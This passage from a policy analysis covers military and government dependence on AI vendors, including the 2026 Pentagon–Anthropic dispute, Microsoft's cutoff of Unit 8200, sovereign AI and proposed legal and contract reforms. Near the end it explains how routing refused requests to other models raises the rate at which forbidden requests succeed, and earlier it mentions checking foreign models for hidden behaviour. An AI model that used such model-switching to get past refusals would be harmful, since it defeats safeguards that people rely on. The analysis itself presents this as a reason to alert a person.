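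The practical damage was probably small. The cut-off lasted less than three weeks, Anthropic's older models kept working, and there are no public reports that it disrupted an allied military operation. Defence planners worry more about the precedent, because a ministry that had built its targeting or logistics around one of the models that were cut off would have had no time to replace it.

### What sovereign AI can buy

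Many governments now want "sovereign AI", meaning models, data or computers that they control. Europe controls less than 5 percent of the world's AI infrastructure, compared with 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China, according to figures from the German economist Clemens Fuest reported by DW. Britain has a £1.1 billion AI sovereignty plan, according to SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan*. Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections that a single frontier model will cost $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027. The whole British plan might pay for one such model, which would be out of date within a year or so.

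Countries that spend heavily on national data centres can still depend on other countries for their AI. About 70 percent of the sovereign AI projects tracked by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, have a foreign partner, usually an American one. The United Arab Emirates has invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024 but still relies on US chips. To get them, it accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

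Woodward and Rogoyski recommend the cheaper option of running models domestically without trying to train the best ones. A country could build secure data centres for tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars and use them to run open-weight or licensed models for its most sensitive work. This looks like good value for a defence ministry, because much military use of language models is summarising and drafting, which an older model can do adequately. It is worse value in cyber defence, where an attacker may have the newer model.

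The cheaper plan has a political weakness, because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The Chinese government could stop companies from publishing future versions, and in July 2026 the US government was reportedly considering limits on the models already available. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights rather than rely on a download site, although a saved copy becomes outdated. A military would also have to check a Chinese model for hidden behaviour.

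Europe has paid before to reduce its dependence on American technology. It built the Galileo satellite navigation system although the American GPS signal was free, partly because the United States could deny the signal in a crisis. Galileo took decades and cost billions of euros, but a navigation satellite, unlike a frontier model, stays useful for many years. Tinline (2026) is more optimistic, arguing in *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch* that Britain can develop military AI without giving up its autonomy or its American alliance.

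### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The Israeli case differs because it was the vendor that cut off service. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls by Palestinian civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. The unit collected millions of calls a day, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

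Microsoft (2025) had announced in May that an earlier review found no evidence that the Israeli military had broken its terms or used its technology to harm people. It also acknowledged that it could not see how customers used software on their own servers. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* says the review found no evidence partly because "those who knew most told the least". Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF’s use* reports that some of the staff who managed Unit 8200's projects had served in the unit or were still reservists in it.

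The second review relied on Microsoft's own records, such as accounts and internal messages, because the company would not open a customer's files. These records supported parts of the Guardian's account by showing that the Israeli defence ministry was using storage in the Netherlands and AI services. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had "ceased and disabled" certain cloud storage and AI subscriptions (Smith, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). A cloud company can learn a good deal about a customer's usage from its own billing records, but Anthropic had no such records for Claude Gov, which ran on other companies' machines.

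Microsoft may have had motives other than principle. Employees and activists had protested for months, and IHRB adds that the company was alarmed by its exposure to EU law, which arose because the servers were in Europe. If so, another outside government had some influence over an Israeli intelligence programme simply because the data was stored in the Netherlands.

The unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon Web Services, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* puts the amount at up to 8,000 terabytes. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. Microsoft's decision came seven weeks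 after the article, so the unit probably lost some tools and convenience but kept the recordings.

When Microsoft finished its review in June 2026, it was still selling other software, cloud and AI services, including translation, to the defence ministry. The company promised stricter checks before signing national security contracts and periodic reviews afterwards. The head of its Israeli subsidiary and several other managers left that spring.

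Israel did not publicly punish Microsoft as the Pentagon punished Anthropic. Microsoft has lost government business, and Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026) reports that two finance ministry departments are replacing its Office programs with Google's. But Amazon and Google had won Nimbus, the main government cloud contract, in 2021, so ministries had a reason to leave Microsoft anyway.

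The Nimbus contract also shows how a customer can guard against being cut off by its vendors. The Guardian reported in October 2025 that the contract forbids Amazon and Google to suspend Israel's access, even if they think it has broken their terms of service. Lawfare described Microsoft's decision as proof that companies as well as governments can use "kill switches". A buyer with two large vendors competing for its business can apparently get them to give up that power, but Washington can still order a cutoff because no contract excuses an American company from an export order.

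### Law, market size and ownership

| | Power to compel the vendor | The vendor's commercial need for the customer | Who else can interfere |
|---|---|---|---|
| France and Mistral | Requisition and priority orders | High, as a leading home customer | The US, through chips |
| China and its developers | Duty to assist, requisition, mobilisation | High, since most have their main market at home | The US, through chips |
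| Britain and NATO with US vendors | Weak against a company based abroad | Low | The US, through export controls |
| Israel and Microsoft | Weak against a company based abroad | Low | The US, and the EU where it hosts the data |

France, China and the United States can all legally require a company to put military orders first. They differ more in their courts and in how public a dispute can become. A French or American developer can refuse publicly and ask a judge to decide, whereas a Chinese developer that did so would take a much greater risk, and people outside China might never hear of it.

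Market size explains why the Pentagon can set terms that Britain can't. According to Chatham House, a June 2026 US directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit government use. If Britain did the same, a few vendors might change their terms, but the others could stop selling to it and lose little business. Market size also helps explain Israel's leverage in the Nimbus contract, since it offered all its ministries' business at once.

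Who lost access in June depended on ownership and location. Britain would still have lost Mythos if it had spent ten times as much with Anthropic, because Anthropic is subject to American law. Britain once had its own leading developer, DeepMind, but Google bought it in 2014. DeepMind is still based in London, but its parent company is in California. Since 2022, British ministers have been able to block such a sale on security grounds.

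A country that buys from a European AI company still faces this problem, but with a different government. If Poland's army switched from an American model to Mistral, it would no longer have to worry about a letter from the US Commerce Department, at least for the model itself. But French ministers can order French companies to serve French forces first.

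## What rules could limit coercion without giving vendors a veto?

Congress can change Washington's powers over American developers, though foreign customers cannot, and the Pentagon's lawyers can write better contracts. Most of the proposals restrain officials. A few address the military's fear that a vendor will fail it in a war, and without them a defence ministry has little reason to give up its harsher powers.

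### A narrower definition of supply chain risk

The D.C. Circuit reads Section 4713 to mean that a company can pose a supply chain risk by openly refusing a contract term and training its model to decline some work. CCIA has criticised that reading, and Judge Henderson looked for malice and found none. Congress could adopt her approach by amending the definition so that "maliciously" applies to every act it lists. An agency would then need evidence of hostile intent.

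An intent test would weaken the law where the government needs it most. A Chinese supplier may have to obey a Chinese intelligence agency even if it wishes the United States no harm. US officials might know that the agency could compel the company, yet have no evidence that the company wanted to help it.

An exemption for suppliers that are open about their limits would do less damage. Section 4713 already bars agencies from excluding a supplier "based solely on the fact of foreign ownership". Congress could also bar them from excluding a supplier solely because it disclosed its limits before signing or declined new terms later. The word "solely" would weaken this protection, because an official who wants to exclude a vendor can usually find a second reason. The judges in Washington found two in Anthropic's case, the model's refusals and the argument over an overseas operation.

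Congress could also require the agency to explain why an excluded supplier is riskier than its replacements. The government would have struggled to do this for Claude, because it conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box". Judges could apply this test without ruling on an official's motives. Comparing classified products might take time, but the agency has to choose a replacement anyway.

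These ideas come mostly from the litigation, and Congress has done little with them so far. A U.S. House bill drafted in January, the *Federal Acquisition Security Council Improvement Act of 2026*, would amend the same part of the US Code and could include such a change. Brad Carson and other former defence and intelligence officials have asked Congress to investigate the designation, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group Carson leads. An investigation could be useful whichever side its sponsors favour, because committees can demand internal messages that would help establish the officials' motives.

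### Notice, and a hearing before someone else

TechNet and other trade associations argued that the Pentagon owed Anthropic 30 days' notice, and that an exclusion this broad amounts to debarment and calls for a similar procedure. The D.C. Circuit accepted prompt notice after the exclusion, but Congress could require more.

The Pentagon invoked the emergency exception even though it planned to keep using Claude for months. A firm rule could let an agency skip advance notice only if the agency itself has stopped using the product. A military that finds malicious code in a system will switch it off that day, so it would easily meet this condition.

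The rule should also keep anyone who negotiated with the vendor, as Michael did, from judging the dispute. An official from another office could hear both sides and answer the vendor's evidence in writing. That official would also have to address milder options. Senator Warren named two in March, when she told Hegseth that the Pentagon could have ended the contract or kept Claude on unclassified systems, according to her office's *Sen. Warren questions DOD about Anthropic blacklist that 'appears to be retaliation'* (2026).

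A truly hostile supplier could use the 30 days to do harm. The agency could refuse all updates then, which would remove most of the danger from a model like Claude Gov that the vendor cannot reach after delivery. Refusing updates would help less with OpenAI's arrangement, because OpenAI runs the filters, so the agency might have to suspend the service.

A hearing also does little for a company if the secretary has already decided the outcome, though it helps more if officials have misunderstood a product.

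A statute that limited these rights to "domestic" companies would be hard to draft, because many American firms have foreign owners. After the Hesai ruling, covering only American-owned firms might also offer less protection than the Constitution already requires.

### No orders about unrelated customers

On 2 March 2026 Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, announced an amendment to the Defense Production Act that would bar federal agencies from "retaliating" against technology vendors, according to *Silicon Valley Democrat to target retaliation against tech vendors amid Anthropic fallout* (2026), an article carried by QOSHE. Congress has since passed only a stopgap extension of the Act, and there is no sign that the ban has become law.

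A ban on retaliation requires someone to prove a motive, and two courts have already disagreed about Hegseth's. It would be easier to apply a rule limiting an agency's control to what a contractor delivers to it and what the contractor uses to do the work. Hegseth's order against "any commercial activity" would have failed under that rule, whatever his motive.

The government later conceded that Hegseth's order had no legal basis, but 27 days passed between his post and the California injunction, and in that time a cautious contractor had to assume he meant what he wrote. Congress could add a safe harbour that protects contractors from losing a bid, a contract or a clearance for dealing with a vendor outside their government work, and lets them ignore any contrary instruction that does not come in a formal order. Under that rule, a lawyer could have told a contractor on the evening of the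 post that it was safe to ignore.

Sometimes the government has a good reason to look at a contractor's other dealings. Compromised equipment in a company's main network could leak defence data even if no government contract paid for the equipment. Congress could still ban a named supplier by statute, as it did with Huawei, though that takes longer than issuing an order. A safe harbour would also be hard to enforce against quiet pressure, such as a phone call or a slightly lower score on the next bid.

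### Limits set by Congress

If a statute forbade a use, the Pentagon's contract term "any lawful use" would exclude it. A vendor could then accept the term without giving up that limit, and the government could no longer object that unelected executives had set the limit.

The main bill that could set such rules this year is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill, for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The Senate committee's version would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and makes it somewhat more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and stop it. The military would have to keep records of how the weapon selected targets, and a central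 file of failures and near misses. The bill would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

A defence secretary could not repeal those rules with a memorandum. Those rules would therefore fix a weakness in OpenAI's contract, which depends partly on "Department policy".

Even if signed into law, however, the Senate text would not have ended the dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic's contract ruled out lethal autonomous warfare altogether, while the Arms Control Association describes the text as largely endorsing lethal autonomous weapons and urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The text is also less specific on domestic surveillance than the separate bills from Democratic senators.

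Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate on 2 June. It classes "domestic person-based analysis" as a high-consequence use, alongside lethal targeting. Before the military deployed a system for a high-consequence use, an official at least as senior as an undersecretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to confirm in writing that the system had passed realistic tests and a legal review and had a fallback. The Pentagon would notify Congress 15 days before deployment, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances.

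Gillibrand's definitions cover any "dossier, watchlist, score, profile" or similar record built around an identifiable person. Defining the record is a promising way to regulate purchased data, because the definition applies however the military obtained the information. The approval rule is less reassuring, because an official who wants a use, such as Michael, an undersecretary, could be senior enough to approve it.

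Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, introduced six days later, concentrates on weapons. It would bar an unmanned weapon that lost contact with its operators from choosing new targets. An operator could select a particular formation of enemy tanks in advance, but not every tank of a certain model. The bill would also hold the Pentagon to its own AI ethics principles as they stood on 1 January 2025. OpenAI claims that its contract similarly freezes the rules, but Schiff's bill specifies the date. Frozen principles can become outdated, and only Congress could change them.

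The House has been more interested in speed. A draft from the House Armed Services Committee included a "rapid deployment framework" for AI models and an update of the policy on autonomous systems.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its defence authorisation bill by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*, and the House passed its own on 22 July. In the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, Allison McManus was still urging Congress in October to add "robust guardrails". The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December, which both chambers still had to pass. It is unconfirmed whether the Senate's limits on autonomous weapons survived the negotiations.

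In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 votes to 199. The bill would have stopped intelligence and law enforcement agencies from buying many of the records they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate never voted on it.

Even a clear statute can be hard to enforce on a classified network. People who do not know that an agency has profiled them cannot easily sue, and in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) the Supreme Court denied standing to plaintiffs who could show only that surveillance was likely. For weapons, the Senate committee would rely on the Pentagon's independent testing office, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. A contract limit can still supplement a statute by giving a second party grounds to object.

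### Leaving and arguing under a contract

Much of the February crisis was about what would happen if Anthropic and the Pentagon parted, and the contract could have settled that in advance. An exit clause could let either side leave after nine months' notice, with the price and restrictions unchanged until then. The move off Claude lasted until about October, so six months' notice would have been slightly too short. The military would dislike being unable to remove the restrictions during the exit, and the vendor would dislike having to support a customer it had fallen out with, perhaps during a war.

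Disputes need a similar rule. The Pentagon's prototype agreements could require developers to keep working during a dispute, as ordinary contractors must. The Pentagon already has a proportionate penalty for a vendor that stops work. Trope explains that officials record each contractor's performance at least once a year and consult the record before awarding new work. A company that stopped work would hurt its chances of winning the next contract but keep its civilian customers.

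The Pentagon has handled far more expensive failures by terminating the contract. In 1991 it terminated General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas's contract for the A-12, a Navy stealth aircraft, for default. Trope notes that the Pentagon usually keeps considering bids from companies that have defaulted.

It is harder to decide whether a particular use breaks the usage policy. Contract appeals boards are too slow for a question about tomorrow's operation. A small panel with security clearances could answer within days, but if it could halt the operation, it would hold the veto that the government refuses to give a vendor. The operation would therefore have to continue while the panel deliberated. If the panel ruled for the vendor, the vendor could leave without serving out its exit period.

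That arrangement is risky for the vendor because its model could spend two weeks building profiles of Americans before the panel rules, and no award could undo that. A developer might accept this risk in borderline cases but refuse it for the uses it most wants to prevent, and careful drafting probably can't remove that disagreement.

Testing addresses the government's other fear, that a vendor might tamper with a model before delivery. The contract could require the vendor to deliver a fixed version, and the military would keep the old version until the new one passed the military's own tests. Cloud companies and the Pentagon already tested each new Claude model in a similar way. They could also test for refusals, using prompts that resemble real missions. A commander would then know beforehand that a model declines certain medical or chemical questions, and could use another tool for those.

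Congress has begun to move in this direction. LawAI lists a framework for assessing AI models among the provisions of last year's defence act. In October a bipartisan group of senators proposed reporting requirements for large AI contractors and voluntary guidance (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Thorough testing conflicts with the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models, however, and it cannot catch everything.

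### Making models replaceable

Wei and Shu propose putting every commercial model behind a layer of software that the state owns. The layer would receive each request, choose a model and convert its answer into a standard format. It would then apply the military's rules, log the model's version and send important cases to a person for approval. If a vendor withdrew, the layer would route that vendor's work to another model. Officials could also keep a model at one version, or return to an earlier one after a bad update.

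The design is sensible, but its performance is unknown. Wei and Shu present it as the public outline of a proprietary system and withhold the details. Maven already offers several vendors' models, which is some evidence that the basic idea works, although Palantir, not the state, owns the layer around them.

Keeping vendors replaceable costs money even when nothing goes wrong. If the military uses models for 50 kinds of task and keeps three vendors ready, it has 150 combinations to test, and each new model adds 50 more. It also has to pay for secure computers that can run the backups, and it may have to avoid any feature that only one vendor offers.

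Escrow is another form of insurance. A software supplier deposits its code with a neutral third party, which releases it to the customer if, for example, the supplier goes bankrupt. With a model like Claude Gov, a copy of the weights is already in a secure government cloud, so after a break the military would mainly lack a licence to keep using it. A contract could extend that licence for a year. But if the extension dropped the usage policy, a vendor that refused a use would end up allowing it, and few developers would sign. The usage restrictions would therefore have to remain in force during the extension.

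The NDAA might change the starting point for such talks. Field (2026) reports in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that both chambers' bills would make government purpose rights the default. The Senate's version is narrower and does not address how the rights would pass down to commercial suppliers and subcontractors. Frontier developers are often such suppliers or subcontractors, so it is doubtful that the change would reach their model weights.

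Open-weight models are the most reliable fallback, even if they are less capable than the best closed ones. A military could use a closed model for most work and practise with an open one a few times a year to check that the fallback works.

All of this weakens vendors, because a buyer with a tested substitute has little reason to accept an unwelcome limit. Switching between models also makes trained refusals less effective. Suppose each of three models refuses a forbidden request nine times out of ten. A user with one model succeeds 10 percent of the time, but if the software passes every refused request to the next model, the user succeeds about 27 percent of the time (1 − 0.9³). The figure would be lower if the models tended to fail on the same requests, but anyone who values refusals should still want the software to stop and alert a person instead of trying another model.

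A military that can easily switch models has much less reason to force a vendor to supply it, including by threatening to use the Defense Production Act. But it also loses less by punishing the vendor. The Pentagon showed some restraint in 2026 partly because it still needed Claude. Once any model can be replaced within a week, vendors will depend more on legal protection, which is a good reason to pass the notice and safe harbour rules before the engineering that makes models replaceable is finished.

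### The February deadline under two of these rules

Suppose Anthropic's agreements had included a nine-month exit clause, and the law had required 30 days' notice and a hearing before an official who had no part in the negotiations. Under those rules, an agency still using a product could not claim an emergency.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Under the two rules |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump and Hegseth announce the break | The Pentagon gives nine months' notice |
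| 2–4 March | Michael writes his memorandum, Hegseth designates Anthropic, and the company receives the letter | Anthropic receives the memorandum as a proposal |
| Early April | One designation is in force and a court has blocked the other | The company has replied, and the hearing official decides |
| October | The Pentagon has replaced Claude | The same |
| 27 November | The lawsuits continue | The exit period ends |

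Anthropic would still have refused, since it refused under a much worse threat. The military would have kept Claude through the Iran war, as it did, but with a contractual promise of supply. Anthropic would not have had a veto, because OpenAI agreed to "all lawful purposes" the same day and the Pentagon could have moved the disputed work to OpenAI.

The notice rule might have changed how the talks ended. When Michael wrote on 4 March that the two sides were "very close", Hegseth had already signed the designation. Under the rule, the designation would still have been a proposal, which he could have dropped without embarrassment. Amodei's leaked memo would have caused trouble either way.

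Anthropic could also have shown in March that it had no way to shut Claude off, before any decision rested on the belief that it could. It might still have lost, because officials could have argued instead that a vendor can alter a model before delivery, and the D.C. Circuit has since upheld an exclusion on a thin record. But the hearing official would have had to explain in writing why Anthropic was more likely to alter a model than OpenAI or Google.

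Neither rule would have stopped Hegseth from posting his order to contractors, or Trump from telling civilian agencies to drop Claude. Anthropic's customers would still have called that weekend, and without a safe harbour, their lawyers could have given them little guidance.
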